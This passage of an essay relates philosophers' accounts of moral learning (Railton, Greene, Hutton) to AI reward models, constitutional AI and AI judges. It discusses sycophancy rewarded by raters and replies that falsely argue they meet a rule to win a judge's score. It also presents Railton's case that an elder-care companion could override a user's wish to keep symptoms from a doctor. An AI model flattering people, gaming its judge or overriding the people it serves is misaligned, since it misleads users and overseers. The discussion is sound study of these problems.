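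He expects them to work well in ordinary dealings within a group. Children who hit, steal or lie usually see bad results and meet disapproval, so they get many examples and reasonably good feedback. In disputes between groups, though, approval and disapproval come mostly from one's own side. Someone's opinion about climate change has almost no effect on the climate, but it can affect how the neighbors treat them, so a good learner will pick up the opinion that earns approval locally.

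He uses the trial to make the same point. Suppose the prosecutor reads the jury even better than the defense attorney does, and uses hints to play on its racial prejudice until it convicts an innocent man. The defense attorney's case therefore shows that intuitions can be socially effective, but hers are morally good only because Railton wrote the story that way. This is a serious problem for using the example to defend moral intuition, though it doesn't affect Railton's account of how such intuitions develop.

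Greene's claim that conflicting moral intuitions must be wrong at least half the time is true of any two people who contradict each other, but not always of a larger group. If 90 people out of 100 hold the correct view, only 10 are wrong. So disagreement alone doesn't show how unreliable an intuition is, although it does show that feeling certain is weak evidence, since people on both sides feel certain.

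Railton's example of affect correcting a group's prejudice is same-sex marriage. Many Americans changed their minds about it, probably because relatives, friends and co-workers came out and people felt for them. Greene agrees but thinks the case may be unusual. A family hostile to gay people can have a gay child, but a white couple with strong racial prejudices will not unexpectedly have a Black child. In the case of same-sex marriage, the new evidence came from people the learners already loved, and most victims of prejudice have no such connection to the people prejudiced against them.

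Learned feelings can mislead in unrepresentative cases such as the footbridge. In ordinary life, violence against an innocent person nearly always has bad consequences, but in this case people must suppose that it has the best possible consequences. Greene thinks the resulting feeling is a good answer to a different question, whether such acts usually end badly. The slides include a similar argument from physics. People have reliable intuitions about how objects leave straight tubes but not curved ones, and any process that reaches conclusions quickly has to give up some accuracy.

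Railton's polls suggest the reply that if people are judging what sort of person would push, a guarantee about the outcome doesn't make their reaction out of date. He cites studies in which people willing to push scored higher on average for psychopathy and lower for altruism. But whether to push is a separate question from whether to trust someone who pushes, and a decent person might do the right thing in a way that alarms everyone else. Greene goes further and argues that hard moral problems call for judging acts only by their consequences. Learning theory can't establish that by itself, and he acknowledges that his argument also needs basic claims of value, such as that happiness is good.

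*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a paper in the Australasian Journal of Philosophy, grants Railton's account of learning but still concludes that philosophers who appeal to a moral intuition in an argument must also give reasons to trust it. A good learning mechanism isn't enough to make an intuition trustworthy, as Ana's case showed. Her dread accurately predicted Ben's unfair blame, but it was no evidence that she had done wrong.

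### The two conditions applied to reward models

A reward model learns from raters' preferences between pairs of replies. People rarely face situations as strange as standing on a footbridge above a runaway trolley, but a reward model often has to score unfamiliar cases, partly because optimizing against its score leads policies to produce replies unlike any the raters saw.

Reward models also handle new prompts less well than older tests suggested. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released a second version of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, with new, harder material. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it on average, partly because they mostly had to pick the best of four replies instead of the better of two. The inherited leanings toward "freedom" or "love" that Christian and colleagues found in 2026 are a related problem, because they appear on questions that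 the raters' comparisons seldom covered.

Sycophancy shows that raters can also be the wrong trainer, because any harm from flattery comes after the rating, just as the poison's harm comes later for the rat. Collecting more comparisons would make the reward model better at predicting what raters like, but wouldn't make it reward flattery any less. More varied comparisons can help when the problem is too little variety, but a bad trainer calls for a different source of feedback, such as asking people a month later whether the advice helped.

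Alizadeh and colleagues' 2026 work on what base models learn from text shows how tests can hide both problems. The researchers tested models on everyday claims and on ETHICS, a set of short moral scenarios. On the commonsense items, such as whether feeding a neighbor's dog expired meat was clearly wrong, their search method raised the smallest Llama model's accuracy from 65 to 86 percent. On the utilitarian items, which ask which of two experiences is more pleasant, accuracy rose only from 52 to 60 percent, where guessing would give 50. Greene thinks unfamiliar cases require comparing outcomes, as these items do. But the items describe everyday experiences, such as a little brother giggling at hide-and-seek or getting tired enough to nap, so the low scores may partly reflect differences in taste.

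The ETHICS dataset relies on English-speaking raters in the United States, Canada and Britain, and excludes scenarios on which they disagreed. A high score therefore shows that a model agrees with one population about clear cases. In Greene's terms, ETHICS tests morality within a group and leaves out disputes between groups.

The results on human rights are closer to such disputes. The search method reduced errors least for statements about religion, sexual orientation and gender identity, on which societies differ sharply. This fits Greene's prediction, although the test wasn't designed to check it. Some of the "errors" are debatable, because a model that denies that a group has a right may be describing the law in some countries. All the models made fewer errors when the statements said people should have the right.

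### Who can correct the signal

People can notice that a feeling is misleading them. In *Unreliable Emotions and Ethical Knowledge*, Hutton points out that few if any of us are like the Confucian sage, whose emotions always fit their objects. Someone who grows up in a homophobic society may feel indignant at a gay couple kissing in public, although the couple is doing nothing wrong. A bad mood or a hangover can also make an innocent remark seem outrageous. Hutton argues that people with unreliable emotions can still gain moral knowledge from them if they learn to spot warning signs and hold back from forming a belief when they see one.

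Hutton's warning signs include unease about having the emotion, doubt, a bad mood and other people's reactions. Invented numbers show how noticing them could help. Suppose a woman feels indignant 100 times, and the feeling is fitting 60 times. If she always believes it, 60 percent of her beliefs are true. Now suppose she notices a warning sign in 30 of the 40 misleading cases and, by mistake, in 10 of the 60 fitting ones. If she withholds belief whenever she notices a sign, she forms 60 beliefs, and 50 of them, or 83 percent, are true.

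The method works only if the signs appear more often when the emotion is wrong than when it is right. In a town where everyone shares the prejudice, nobody frowns at her indignation, and she may feel no unease about it. Hutton limits the claim to people who are already moderately virtuous, which is reasonable but leaves out many of the people who most need correcting.

Mackenzie (2010), in *Emotions reflection and moral agency*, objects that Greene and Haidt treat emotions as automatic reactions over which people have little reflective control. May (2019) argues more broadly that reasoning is foundational to moral thought. Ordinary cases support both views. If Ana is angry with Ben for breaking his promise and then learns that he was taking his daughter to the hospital, her anger is likely to turn into worry. She doesn't need a series of good experiences with Ben to raise the value she assigns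 him. If he had stayed at home instead, a sincere apology could also ease her anger, as the bargaining theory predicts.

The footbridge case supports Greene's view. Railton reports that even philosophers who conclude that one should push the man remain troubled by the case. A term of discussion barely changed his students' answers about the footbridge, but it did change their answers about self-driving cars. He asked whether a car should swerve to avoid five pedestrians if this would kill someone on a side walkway, and whether it should swerve if this would kill its own passenger. At first, a large majority approved of swerving in the first case, but only 35 percent did in the second. The gap closed over the term as the class discussed the cases, and in later years approval of swerving in the second case reached 65 percent.

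He suggests that the trolley cases make students think about a person's character, while the car cases come to look like choices between general rules. The polls were informal, and public debate about self-driving cars may also have changed the students' views. Still, the contrast suggests that reasons change a feeling most easily when the feeling depends on a belief, as Ana's anger depends on her belief about why Ben stayed away. The horror of pushing someone doesn't depend on expecting a bad result, so promising a good result doesn't remove it.

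A reward model's score doesn't rest on a belief that a user could dispute. The Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary, and no argument could change that. To correct it, engineers would have to collect or reweight comparisons, retrain the reward model and then retrain any policy that had learned from it. Users are often the ones who notice such mistakes, but they can't do any of these things.

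Children can object to their trainers. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), Railton describes how three- and four-year-olds respond when a substitute teacher announces new rules. They will raise their hands before speaking, but if the teacher says that in this classroom children jab a neighbor with a pencil when they want to speak, they refuse and explain that it would hurt the other child, though nobody rewards them for refusing. By contrast, if raters consistently preferred cruel replies, ordinary training would raise those replies' scores, whatever the base model had learned about cruelty. Railton adds that average opinion can't be the standard for AI, because it was very different two or three hundred years ago and people have since criticized and improved it.

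### Judges that follow written principles

A defender of learned scores can respond that a score can come from an AI judge that reads a written principle, reasons about whether a reply follows it and gives a verdict, rather than from a network that only imitates past choices. If the verdict is bad, a critic can point to the sentence responsible, and engineers can rewrite it without collecting new ratings.

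In the second stage of constitutional AI, a model compares pairs of replies according to written principles, and its choices train the reward model. When Anthropic tested this method in 2022, crowd workers found the assistant less harmful than one trained on human ratings of harmlessness, and about as helpful. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on them. A model trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own, and did about as well on math and general knowledge. People outside a company can therefore influence the principles used to train a reward model, although these participants did so before training and could not appeal individual scores.

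In 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method that trained models to recall its written safety rules and reason about them before answering, while a judge that could read the rules scored the answers. The models became better at resisting jailbreaks and refused fewer harmless requests. They also handled harmful requests that were encoded or in other languages, even though their training had included only plain English. This is good evidence that written rules help in unfamiliar cases, at least when a familiar request takes a new form.

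Written principles don't fully control a judge, however. When Lianmin Zheng and colleagues tested AI judges in 2023, the best of them agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But the judges also tended to favor longer replies and were sensitive to the order in which the replies appeared, though no instruction told them to be. Later judges are much more capable, but an unwritten bias is still harder to find than a bad sentence in the written principles. A judge that can follow a good argument may also accept a bad one, so a reply that falsely explains why it satisfies a rule could get a high score.

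Changing a principle also changes only the judge. A policy already trained on the old verdicts keeps behaving the same way until engineers retrain it, much as Greene's camera keeps its settings while the owner takes a picture. A policy that reasons about rules when it answers is easier to correct, because engineers can put a new rule in its instructions, whereas Greene's rat could not be warned in English.

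Applying the rules is the harder problem. Railton points out that principles don't settle what counts as a harm in a particular case, how to compare harms with benefits, or when circumstances have changed so much that a promise no longer binds. The philosopher W. D. Ross listed several basic duties, such as keeping promises, and held that when they conflict, only intuition can decide which is weightier. A judge with a written list of duties has the same problem. If the list includes honesty and kindness, the judge's choice between telling a hard truth and gently avoiding it depends on what it has learned elsewhere, and Greene's two conditions apply to that learning too.

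### Ethical learning without feelings

For this reason, Railton doubts that engineers can make AI ethical either by programming in principles or by aligning it with the preferences of the people it meets. He proposes that artificial systems learn ethics as children do, by predicting how people behave, working with them on shared tasks and correcting their expectations. They would start out curious and willing to trust and cooperate by default, then become more selective with experience. He thinks such a system would not need human feelings, as long as it gave weight to other people's goals for their own sake.

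Railton's best analogy is with organizations. Governments, companies and universities have no unified consciousness and no emotions, but they make plans, keep contracts and hold themselves to norms. So guilt and loyalty, although they help people greatly, may not be necessary for keeping an agreement. But companies also keep agreements because courts and regulators can punish them, and he says people are still working out how to live with such powerful organizations. The analogy supports the claim that norms can govern an agent without feelings, but it also suggests that such an agent may need outside enforcement.

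Railton also suspects that ethical sensitivity grows out of general intelligence, so that removing it would damage other abilities. People high in psychopathy often have trouble with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. He concedes that manipulative people can be clever and successful, but argues that they exploit cooperative communities that they could not have built. An AI system could do the same, learning to model people very accurately in a community that others had built and then exploiting it. Accurate modeling would let it work out what an honest explanation is worth to Ben, but the weight on his interests, 0.5 in Ana's case, has to come from something else.

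Railton wants such systems to have some independence. In the interview he imagines a companion for an elderly person whose vital signs show a problem and who doesn't want the doctor to know. The system should be able to assess whether this wish serves the person's interests, and it might get the answer wrong and learn from the mistake. He accepts this risk because a system that always obeyed would also obey malicious people. But the companion would need feedback about what happened to the person's health and independence, because if it learned only from whether the person was pleased that day, it would learn to keep the secret.
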